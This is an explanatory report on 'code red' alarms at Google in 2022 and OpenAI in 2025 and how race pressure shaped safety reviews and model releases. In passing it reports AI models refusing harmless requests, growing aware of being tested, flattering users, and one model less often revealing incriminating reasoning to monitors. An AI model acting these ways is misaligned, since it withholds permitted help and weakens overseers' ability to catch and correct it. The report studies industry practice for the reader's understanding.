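# "Code red" and race talk at frontier AI companies, and their effect on safety and release decisions

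## What is a "code red", and how could it change a decision?

A "code red" is a company's internal declaration that one problem takes priority over other work. In the artificial intelligence industry, the problem is usually a rival's launch. Google declared a code red in December 2022, after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and three years later, as Goldman (2025) reported, OpenAI declared one over Google's Gemini 3 model. Both companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability and test them for dangerous abilities before releasing them to the public. A code red over a competitor could lead such a company to release a model sooner or test it less. It could also make no difference, because a rival's launch puts pressure on a company even without a code red.

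### Where the phrase comes from

Many American hospitals announce a fire as a "code red". Software companies used colour codes for emergencies long before ChatGPT. The practice began at Google with a yellow tank top belonging to Wayne Rosing, an engineering director, according to The Engineering Manager's *Code Yellow, Code Red*, which follows Steven Levy's book *In The Plex*. Whoever wore the shirt could pull any colleague off their current project with a tap on the shoulder. By 2012 Google also had a code red. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Code Red* (2012) included Richard Hay's photograph of a "Code Red" shirt. Hay explained that red meant "all hands on deck", whereas people could still go home and sleep under a code yellow. *Code-Yellow* (Kehoe and Palino, 2019) describes how LinkedIn used the yellow version to rescue struggling engineering teams.

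Most companies keep their rules for such alarms private, but the software company GitLab publishes its own in *Strategic Priority Codes*, which gives a fair idea of what a code red can do. An executive declares the code red, with a written problem statement, named leads and criteria for ending it. Only one can run at a time. It can take people from any other project, and it should end within a month and must end within three. The permitted triggers include outages, security breaches and strategic threats to the company's market position, so a competitor's product could qualify.

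OpenAI ranks the urgency of product and engineering problems as yellow, orange or red, with red the highest. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described this scale in a December 2025 memo. The Wall Street Journal saw the memo, and Jacobs summarised it in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT*. ChatGPT had already been under a code orange, which Gizmodo, citing the New York Times, dated to October 2025 and linked to a goal of raising ChatGPT's daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

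The December 2025 code red was not OpenAI's first, according to an interview with Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, published as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Leaders had also told employees on earlier occasions to drop lower-priority tasks and concentrate on a single goal, which Chen called a "focusing effort on one particular topic". In a podcast interview reported by PC Gamer, Altman said he expected to declare code reds "once maybe twice a year for a long time" and that they usually last six to eight weeks.

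Chen and Altman were speaking after the code red had become news, when it suited OpenAI to make it sound routine, but their description broadly fits the older engineering practice. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, also spoke of "focus", but Fortune (2025) quoted him too on speeding up the rate of improvement and on a series of releases "starting fairly soon". Unlike focus, speed bears directly on a launch date.

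### From a trained model to a release

A "code red" could affect the checks a model goes through before release. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which are rules on the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an independent group that evaluates AI models, lists what the frameworks share, including timetables for testing during training, before deployment and after it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual order, in which developers test what the model can do, add safeguards if it crosses a threshold, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

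OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was the version in force when Altman declared the code red that December. It covers only dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks AI capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement.

1. Staff run automated safety evaluations, which are tests of whether a model can do, or tends to do, harmful things. They put the results into a Capabilities Report.
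2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the group is unsure it can ask for a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw dangerous help out of the model.
3. For a model over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report: how severe harm could come about, what protections exist, how well they work and what risk remains.
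4. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger protections.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

The group has less power than its place in this sequence suggests. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group's participation; OpenAI said explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". So the person who declares a code red also makes the launch decision, and that person's own appointees give the safety advice. This arrangement is not evidence that Altman ever let a code red affect a launch decision. But if a chief executive came to see a launch as an emergency, the board would be the only formal check on that judgement.

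Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent evaluation of early model versions before their release. In November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it also agreed to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models and systems, some of them unreleased. But if OpenAI were in a hurry, it could shorten outside testing without breaking any rule it has published. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI "may" seek the views of outside experts. Under the Preparedness Framework, it arranges outside capability tests when it judges that a model needs them and when they are "available and feasible".

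When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's safety tests and known risks. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, disclosed that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information into its written reasoning, which makes misbehaviour harder to catch. But outsiders learned this on the day of release, so they could not object beforehand.

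With Astra, the process also delayed a launch. OpenAI's staff concluded that the model could find unknown security flaws and build attacks on well-protected systems without human help, which put it at the highest threshold, "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company then delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen protections. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

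The procedure has changed since the code red, so OpenAI's decisions in December 2025 should be judged by the rules in force then. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI also acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases down.

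### Pressure, belief and words

People who blame "the race" for a hasty launch may mean any of three things. One is competitive pressure, the real risk of losing users, revenue, staff or position to a rival that is ahead. OpenAI was under heavy competitive pressure in late 2025. Jacobs reported that Gemini's monthly users had grown from 450 million in July to 650 million in October, while OpenAI made no profit and depended on raising money from investors. Under such pressure, a company that slows down for safety can also lose ground to its rivals. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders acknowledged that pausing the training of their most capable models for safety work had hurt the company competitively.

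Leaders' beliefs about their company's position can also affect their decisions. By December 2025, Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on several industry tests, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and Altman was telling staff that OpenAI's next model was ahead of Gemini by the company's own measurements. OpenAI was therefore ahead or behind depending on the measure, and two executives looking at the same figures might act differently. Altman has said that it is "good to be paranoid" about possible competitive threats. A company that follows this principle will sometimes react to threats that would not have led to losses.

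The words "code red" may have an effect of their own, and so may the broader race narrative, which describes AI development as a contest that someone will win, whether or not the facts fit. A chief executive could move staff by quiet instruction, without naming a colour. But *The Engineering Manager*, a manager's account of running a code yellow, argues that the name matters because employees can ignore "this needs to be a top priority", whereas a colour that everyone understands settles whose work gives way. This is a plausible explanation of how the name helps to move people, but it gives no particular reason to expect lower safety standards. For the alarm to lower them, it would also have to change what employees feel able to object to, or what risk the person deciding on the launch is willing to accept. The same account warns that war rooms can produce much visible activity without changing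 the work, and that teams may take shortcuts to get the emergency over with, either of which could happen at an AI company.

An earlier release date is the possible effect of a code red that outsiders notice, but it is not by itself a safety failure, because a team with more people may finish the same tests sooner. Release dates also change for reasons unrelated to rivals. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). That September, OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

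A code red is meant to move staff and computing power between tasks, which could help or harm safety. Metz reported in *Not the first time OpenAI declared ‘Code Red’, top executive reveals* that Altman wanted to redirect resources to ChatGPT and delay other efforts, including autonomous AI agents. Slowing work on agents does little harm to safety, but taking people or computers away from safety evaluations could do more.

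The most important effect a code red could have is to lower the standard for release, so that the company runs fewer or shorter tests, or accepts more remaining risk than it otherwise would. This effect is also the hardest to see, because a company can lower its standard and still launch on the planned date. OpenAI's framework relies on "holistic judgment" as well as test scores, so the company could make a more lenient decision without breaking a rule.

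### What would count as evidence

Showing that declaring a code red changed a decision requires knowing what the company would have done if the rival had launched the same product and nobody had declared an emergency. A release soon after a declaration is weak evidence that the declaration caused it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was deploying better models more often than ever. If code reds last six to eight weeks and come once or twice a year, nearly every one will coincide with some release by chance.

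A schedule from before the code red that showed a later launch date would be much better evidence of hurry. So would a record that staff cut an evaluation short, or that outside testers got fewer days than they had for comparable models. Even these would not show whether the code red or the pressure behind it caused the hurry, because both follow the rival's launch. Three kinds of evidence could: a message in which someone gives the code red as the reason for a change, a comparison with an equally threatening launch that did not lead to a code red, or an experiment in which people face identical stakes and only the description differs.

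Chen's statement makes the comparison harder. If OpenAI has declared code reds that the public never heard about, a period that seemed calm to outsiders may have been an emergency within the company, and the publicly known code reds may not be typical.

Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (Bloomberg Law, 2025), the first Bloomberg story on the December 2025 memo, relied on people "familiar with the matter", while other outlets cited the memo itself. A memo that reporters have read is strong evidence of what a leader told staff and which projects were to wait, but weak evidence of what staff then did. Executives write such messages to rouse people, so a memo may sound more alarmed than people at the company are. Readers also usually see only the parts a journalist selected.

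Executives who issue denials know the facts but also have an interest in how they look. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A denial deserves more weight the more specific it is, because a claim like "we ran every test on the list" can be proved false much more easily than "safety comes first." Admissions against a company's interest, like the one about Astra's reasoning, deserve even more weight.

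Anonymous employees may have seen the decision being made and can speak more freely than their managers. They may also have seen only part of it, or left on bad terms, and readers cannot tell which. Several independent accounts that match a document are much stronger evidence than a single account. The new outside assessors will not necessarily provide such accounts. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. An employee's story of a rushed evaluation is therefore still more likely to come out through the press.

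Court documents are often weaker evidence than they sound. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted by ITPro. That is one side's allegation, and a complaint proves nothing on its own. Emails and sworn testimony that emerge in a case are stronger evidence, because people generally wrote the emails with no lawsuit in mind and witnesses risk punishment for lying. But lawyers still choose which emails the court sees.

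## What did Google's code red of 2022 change?

After the code red of December 2022, Google sped up its safety reviews and planned to accept more risk in some products. It opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, although two Google reviewers had advised against it. Leaked documents and recordings provide fairly clear evidence of the change. How much the code red itself contributed is less certain, because ChatGPT's success would have pushed Google to hurry anyway.

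### From caution to alarm

Google had chatbots before ChatGPT and kept them mostly in-house. In 2020 it announced one called Meena but judged it too risky to release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 investigation by The New York Times. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, explained the company's reluctance in an interview in November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He did not think it would be "responsible" for Google to lead the way in letting people produce AI content en masse "without any controls" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

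At first Google's leaders stood by this position. At a staff meeting in early December, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it had long had its own conversational model, LaMDA. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that mistakes would harm Google more than they would harm OpenAI, because people trust Google's answers. Dean said Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2022) republished.

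Google's policy had changed by Christmas 2022. On 21 December, *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business* (Grant and Metz, 2022) reported that Google's management had declared a code red. *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (The New York Times, 2023) later described how the company's whole agenda had changed in nine days. Pichai had decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately, and Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had to persuade the executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council to drop their usual caution.

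Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, also held several meetings with executives in December 2022 at Pichai's invitation (Grant, 2023, *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). They reviewed the AI strategy, approved plans and suggested ways to add chatbot features to the search engine. Google now intended to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023.

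Google's executives were responding to a loss they feared, in a business worth $149 billion a year. Google had lost very little to ChatGPT at this point. ChatGPT had just passed a million users, while Google had billions and held at least 90% of the search market. A Morgan Stanley analyst thought chatbots could take some of that market but remained confident in Google's position. D. Sivakumar, a former Google research director, was more worried. Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (2023) reproduced a passage in which he called it a "moment of significant vulnerability".

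In a March 2023 interview, published as Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), Pichai said "I did not issue a code red" and that other people had probably sent emails using the phrase. He agreed, however, that he was asking teams to "move with urgency". The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023) then attributed the declaration to someone in management and added that it had told employees to shift time and resources to AI. Casey Newton, one of the podcast's hosts, understood that many employees' promotions and bonuses now depended on AI goals, which would have given them a personal incentive to comply whatever Pichai called the order.

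### Faster reviews and a lower bar

Much of what is known about the new review process comes from a slide presentation that Grant saw in January 2023. Google had set up a "Green Lane" that pushed the employees who check AI products for fairness and ethical problems to approve them faster. Teams developing AI would also find ways to conduct their own reviews, and the company would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Altman replied on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful.

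In the presentation, Google gave priority to accuracy, safety and blocking misinformation for a demonstration of the search chatbot. Its other AI products had "a lower bar", according to Engadget's *Google may soon demo an AI Search chatbot amid pressure from ChatGPT*, which summarised Grant's article. Google would try to "curb" hateful, dangerous or false output from those products rather than prevent it.

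Pichai told Hard Fork that the Green Lane was about efficiency. He said that bottlenecks form when many parts of a large company move at once, and that removing them did not weaken Google's commitment to safety. This is a fair defence of faster reviews, because a product can wait weeks for a check that takes a day. But it covers only part of the plan, because Google could shorten the wait without lowering its standards for approval.

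Jen Gennai, who led the Responsible Innovation group that checked Google's products against its AI principles, had already told her staff in December that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google scored each product's readiness for release in several categories. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai said a product might not need to score 99%; "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". The threshold for child safety stayed at 100%.

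This is the best evidence that Google lowered a standard as well as moving faster, but it has limits. Gennai was speaking loosely about what might happen, and without knowing how Google calculated the scores, outsiders cannot tell how much more bias a product at 80% would show. The exemption for child safety also suggests that managers chose which standards to relax.

In a recording that The New York Times reviewed, Gennai told her staff about a meeting at which Walker had addressed the review council. By her account, his message was "This is the company priority", followed by "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Walker told the executives to fast-track AI projects, though some of them replied that they would maintain safety standards. Gennai's account of Walker's words is second-hand, but she gave it to colleagues as guidance for their work, which makes it more credible than a later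 recollection for the press.

Even before Google began speeding up its review process during the code red, many AI features could have reached the public without an ethics review. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, with exceptions that included research papers, some of the cloud division's work, and sensitive areas such as biometrics and products for children.

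### Bard and the disputed risk review

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023. It opened the chatbot to "trusted testers" first and promised a public release "in the coming weeks" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). On 7 February, Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January, launched a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Mollman (2023) judged that the speed of that launch caught Google off guard.

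Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, presented the launch as a contest with Google, which he called the "800-pound gorilla" of search. He told The Verge, a technology news site, "I want people to know that we made them dance", as quoted in Neuron Makers' *Code Red*. Pichai responded on Hard Fork that Nadella had probably made the remark so that interviewers would ask Pichai about it. He added that talk of a "race" and of being first sometimes concerned him, because AI could do serious harm. In May he wrote in the Financial Times that "building AI responsibly is the only race that really matters", as quoted by PYMNTS.

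Meanwhile, when Google introduced Bard, the chatbot gave false information about the James Webb Space Telescope in one of the company's own demonstrations. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 7%, erasing about $100 billion in market value, according to ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*. Dean's warning about "reputational risk" proved right within two months. However, investors punished an embarrassing public error, which gives a company a reason to check its demonstrations but not necessarily to look for less visible harms.

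One employee who tested Bard before its public release called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and another that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Bloomberg reported that nearly 7,000 people saw the message and many agreed that Bard's answers were poor.

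In March, two members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation of Bard and recommended blocking its release. Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the risks, according to people who spoke to The New York Times. She replied that the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and had listed further risks and harms, not fewer. According to Google, these internal debates were the reason it called Bard an experiment and limited its release.

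Gennai also told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. In her replies, she disputed that she had made the risks look smaller, but she did not deny removing the recommendation and gave a reason for doing so. If the senior leaders saw only her version, they may not have known that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. Comparing the two versions would settle most of this, but neither is public.

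In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an anonymous former employee later repeated the allegation, claiming that staff who asked to examine Bard's data more closely were told Google had to get to market "because we are losing to ChatGPT". Google dismissed these as old claims from a single former employee that did not accurately describe how it launches products. The account adds little to the evidence, because the source may be one of the people who spoke to reporters in 2023.

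Google still showed some caution when it opened Bard to some users on 21 March. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, and Pichai said that Google was holding back stronger models until it could be sure of handling them well. He compared Bard to "a souped-up Civic" racing against more powerful cars. Some employees told Bloomberg that the checks had been sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors. But Pichai was promising to upgrade Bard to a more capable model within days, so the extra protection from using a weak one was brief.

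### How much of this was the code red?

The order to give AI priority is closely linked to the changes in review. Walker passed it to the review council and Gennai passed it to the ethics reviewers, so the people responsible for raising concerns heard that the company now wanted speed. Gennai gave faster releases as the reason for compromising. The timing also fits, since Dean had defended caution to the whole staff earlier the same month. Without an order from the top, Google might still have built Bard quickly, but its reviewers would probably have had more freedom to object.

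Other companies became less cautious without a known code red. At Microsoft, Nadella had been pushing every product team to adopt AI since the summer of 2022. In October, before ChatGPT's release, Microsoft moved most members of one of its largest AI ethics teams to other groups, and in March 2023 it laid off the rest. That month Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to stop and worry about fixable problems, The New York Times reported. Microsoft replied that hundreds of its employees still worked on ethics. At Meta, employees circulated memos urging the company to speed up its approval of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

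These cases suggest that the prospect of a large new market was enough to weaken caution. They are imperfect comparisons with Google, since Microsoft was attacking Google's main business rather than defending its own. Even so, they make it hard to argue that the words "code red" had much effect of their own. Pichai's decision could have had the same effect under another name, and the leaked material doesn't show whether the name mattered.

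Competition in general had more influence on Bard's release date. Google's leaders wanted an answer to ChatGPT, and they announced Bard a day before Microsoft's event. Pichai said it was "tough to say" how much safety concerns, rather than the difficulty of finding the right product, had kept Google from releasing a chatbot in 2022. If finding the right product was the main obstacle, some of Google's apparent haste came from learning from OpenAI what people wanted.

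Google's restrictions on research began before the code red. In 2020 it blocked a paper on the dangers of large language models by its ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and in January 2022 it blocked another paper critical of the technology, by El Mahdi El Mhamdi. Both decisions came before ChatGPT existed, so the code red cannot explain them.

The ethics staff had also been losing influence for years before the code red weakened it further. More than a dozen current and former employees told Bloomberg that the turning point was the departure of Gebru and Mitchell, whom Google pushed out in late 2020 and early 2021. In January 2023 the responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance, but these were part of about 12,000 layoffs across the company. Employees also described one benefit of the code red. Engineers had previously struggled to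 get access to Google's most advanced models, and Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, saw "some positive changes" afterward.

### Google's releases since

In February 2024 Google suspended image generation in Gemini, the chatbot it had previously called Bard. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests that clearly should not show a range. The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Fox Business reported that he promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned. Google had thus released a feature without testing its safeguards well enough, more than a year after the code red.

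By then Google had disbanded Gennai's group and moved its work to compliance and trust-and-safety teams under Walker, who had told the review council to fast-track AI. The former employee who spoke to Fox Business claimed that the focus of reviews then shifted from how a model might affect users to what risk it posed to the business. No document supports that claim.

In a report to the OECD, Google has since described a more formal process for its most capable models, with two kinds of testing before a model moves beyond development. Evaluations mainly test for known risks, while in "red-teaming" testers attack the model to find unknown risks as well. Google also cited its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024. It had no such framework in 2022, and outsiders had to learn about its thresholds from leaks. The new rules concern severe dangers, though, and would not necessarily have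 stopped the release of a chatbot that gave bad diving advice.

The founders also stayed involved after the emergency. In early 2025 Brin complained to researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, that its products were "overrun with filters" and that Google "can't keep building nanny products". A year later, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Gemini's chief was still working with both of them.

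## What did OpenAI's code red of 2025 change?

The code red that Sam Altman declared on 1 December 2025 moved OpenAI staff from advertising, shopping tools and other side projects to ChatGPT. Ten days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which several news outlets described as a hurried answer to Google. Competition may well have brought the release forward, but the code red probably did not, because Altman had already promised in his memo that a new model would come out the following week. OpenAI published many more safety results for GPT-5.2 than for its predecessor. Most were better, although one version of the model became easier to trick into giving forbidden answers.

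### From orange to red

OpenAI had been worried about ChatGPT for months. After GPT-5 launched in August, users complained that it was colder than earlier models, less helpful with simple tasks and too cautious, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. ChatGPT's usage had also levelled off since the summer. In October, during the code orange, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, sent employees the memo that set the target for daily users.

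Part of the problem came from a safety fix. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had made its GPT-4o model less flattering after some users developed delusions, and people then used ChatGPT less. Casey Newton's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (Platformer, 2025) described how the company spent much of the following months trying to win back that engagement without repeating the harm. It concluded that people who favored growth were increasingly winning the arguments inside OpenAI. The article disclosed that Newton's partner works at Anthropic, a rival.

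OpenAI released GPT-5.1, a warmer model, on 12 November, while the code orange was in force. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the quick-answering version, Instant, gave acceptable answers in 88.3% of difficult conversations about mental health, down from 94.4% for the October version of GPT-5. On emotional reliance, or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, the score fell from 98.6% to 94.5%. Both scores were far above those of the August version, and early measurements with real users were too uncertain to confirm a decline. This is weak evidence that the code orange reduced safety somewhat, but the declines came in the areas where a push for engagement would be most likely to cause them.

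Google released Gemini 3 less than a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Shortly before declaring the code red, Altman warned staff to expect "rough vibes" and "temporary economic headwinds", according to Goldman's *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025). Visits to ChatGPT's website fell to 5.84 billion in November, the second monthly decline of the year, while visits to Gemini's rose 14% to 1.35 billion. ChatGPT still had more than four times as many. But *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) cites a person who said Altman thinks of a new competitor as something like a pandemic, which a company must fight before it spreads.

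### What the memo ordered

Altman told employees that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and called for a "surge" to improve it. He wanted the chatbot to be more personal, faster and more reliable, and to "answer a wider range of questions", according to the Wall Street Journal's report, as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* (2025). Answering a wider range of questions meant, in part, refusing fewer requests. By faster, he meant quicker replies, which do not directly affect how long OpenAI tests a model.

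To free people for this work, OpenAI delayed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and Pulse, a personal assistant that prepares a daily digest. Altman encouraged temporary transfers between teams and set up a daily call for the people responsible for improving ChatGPT. NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push, Reveals Internal Memo*, a syndicated report with its own sources, said that OpenAI was also asking some staff working on advertising, agents and shopping to focus on the chatbot instead.

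Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford pointed out that OpenAI was counting on advertising and shopping to help it break even by 2030, so these delays postponed income that the company needed. An employee who worked on ChatGPT told them that the mood was focused rather than panicked, and that the company had been getting distracted. On this account, the code red helped the company focus, much as its defenders say such alarms do, and the work it delayed was mostly commercial.

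One instruction was more directly connected to safety. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman wanted to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", which include the one-click ratings that users give to answers. A company can train a model to produce more of what users rate highly, instead of relying on professionals to judge the answers. OpenAI's earlier shift towards this method had helped to make GPT-4o so flattering. Altman believed that the company had since dealt with the worst of that problem and could now have the method's benefits. These included a large increase in daily use, which a person who had worked on GPT-4o described as a "wow" bump.

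Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* reported that Altman also wrote that OpenAI should be "at the top of things like LM arena". LM Arena is a website that ranks models by asking people to choose the better of two answers. People sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, so a model that ranks highly may also be more willing to encourage a false belief. Following the memo could therefore have made ChatGPT less safe even if OpenAI skipped no tests and changed no release dates.

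It is unclear whether that happened. GPT-5.2 was close to release when Altman sent the memo, so it is weak evidence of the effects of his instruction. A fair test would compare later models, which OpenAI had time to train differently, and separate the effects of the new use of ratings from those of other changes.

OpenAI delayed loosening one restriction during the code red. It had promised an "adult mode", which would allow sexually explicit conversations, for December 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reported that the company expected to launch it in the first quarter of 2026 instead. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, explained that staff were still working on identifying teenagers without misclassifying adults. Adult mode would probably have increased engagement, so the delay is some evidence that the code red did not override every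 safety concern. The evidence is limited because giving children access by mistake would also have been very damaging for the company.

### Did OpenAI hurry GPT-5.2?

The main evidence that OpenAI hurried is a report by Tom Warren of The Verge, reproduced in Awesome Capital (2025). Warren's sources told him that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the date up to the 9th because of pressure from competitors. They also said that the model was ready. OpenAI released it on 11 December, so the change brought the release forward by at most about three weeks.

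The gap between releases had shortened. By 9to5Mac's dates, GPT-5.1 came 97 days after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 came 29 days after GPT-5.1. But Simo told Axios that OpenAI works on several versions at once, so the short gap does not mean that staff built or tested GPT-5.2 in a month.

On the day GPT-5.2 launched, Simo told reporters that the code red "helps with the release of this model" but was not the reason for launching that week. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports her remarks and the company's statement that selected customers had been trying the model for "several weeks". These customers included Box, Notion, Shopify and Zoom. If the statement is accurate, a working version of the model existed before the code red.

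The customers' trials show less about safety. Companies like Box were testing how well the model read documents and wrote code, not whether it would help someone build a weapon or encourage a suicidal user. OpenAI may also have changed the model after giving it to them. The trials are good evidence that OpenAI didn't put GPT-5.2 together in ten days, but the launch could still have been hurried.

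Max Schwarzer, who led the team responsible for the later stages of training, made the stronger claim that OpenAI had talked about "this specific week" many months earlier, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is here*. This is hard to reconcile with Warren's report, though both could be true if OpenAI discussed that week in the summer, let its plans slip to a later one, and then returned to the first when a rival did well. Schwarzer was speaking at a press briefing where OpenAI wanted to dispel the impression of panic, but his claim was specific, and colleagues would have known if it was false. A planning document from early November would settle the question.

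In the code red memo of 1 December, Altman told staff that a new reasoning model would arrive the following week, so OpenAI had settled on roughly the final date by the time it declared the emergency. iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week Amid 'Code Red'* (2025), like some other summaries of The Verge's story, linked the earlier date to the code red, but Warren attributed it to pressure from competitors. If the date moved, it most likely moved in the two weeks between Gemini 3's launch and the memo. Worry about Google could then have led to both the new date and the code red, without one causing the other.

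Some employees reportedly wanted more time before the launch, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*. That would suggest that managers were in more of a hurry than some of their staff. The reporting does not connect the employees' request to unfinished safety tests, which would make it much more serious. They probably wanted to improve the model's quality, since GPT-5.2 turned out to be clearly weak at writing. Altman admitted at a meeting with developers in January that OpenAI had "screwed up" the model's writing and had put its effort into coding and reasoning instead, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*.

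### The safety tests

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2, is longer than the GPT-5.1 addendum and covers more tests, which one might not expect if OpenAI had cut its safety testing to meet an earlier date. The addendum has four pages of text and reports three groups of tests: forbidden content, attempts to trick the model, and harmful requests that include images. The GPT-5.2 card has 26 pages. It adds results on deception, false statements, health advice, bias and attacks hidden in emails, among other topics, and 11 separate tests of dangerous capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI research.

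OpenAI also tested final versions of GPT-5.2 for abilities in cybersecurity and AI research, whereas it had tested "near-final" versions of GPT-5.1. Testing the final version is safer because training can change a model's behaviour until the end, but it is harder to fit into a shortened schedule.

Two outside organisations tested GPT-5.2, whereas the GPT-5.1 addendum had reported no outside tests. Irregular, a security company, gave the model a series of hacking challenges, and it succeeded in 83% of its attempts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Apollo Research tested for strategic deception and sabotage. It concluded that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe through scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals), but might be more aware of being tested than some earlier OpenAI models.

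The longer system card makes it harder to argue that the code red led OpenAI to abandon its usual checks, but it does not prove that OpenAI did more testing. It includes GPT-5.1's scores on many of the additional tests, so OpenAI ran them on that model at some point, possibly before launching it. Both cards also supplement the original GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI could have relied on more heavily for the smaller update.

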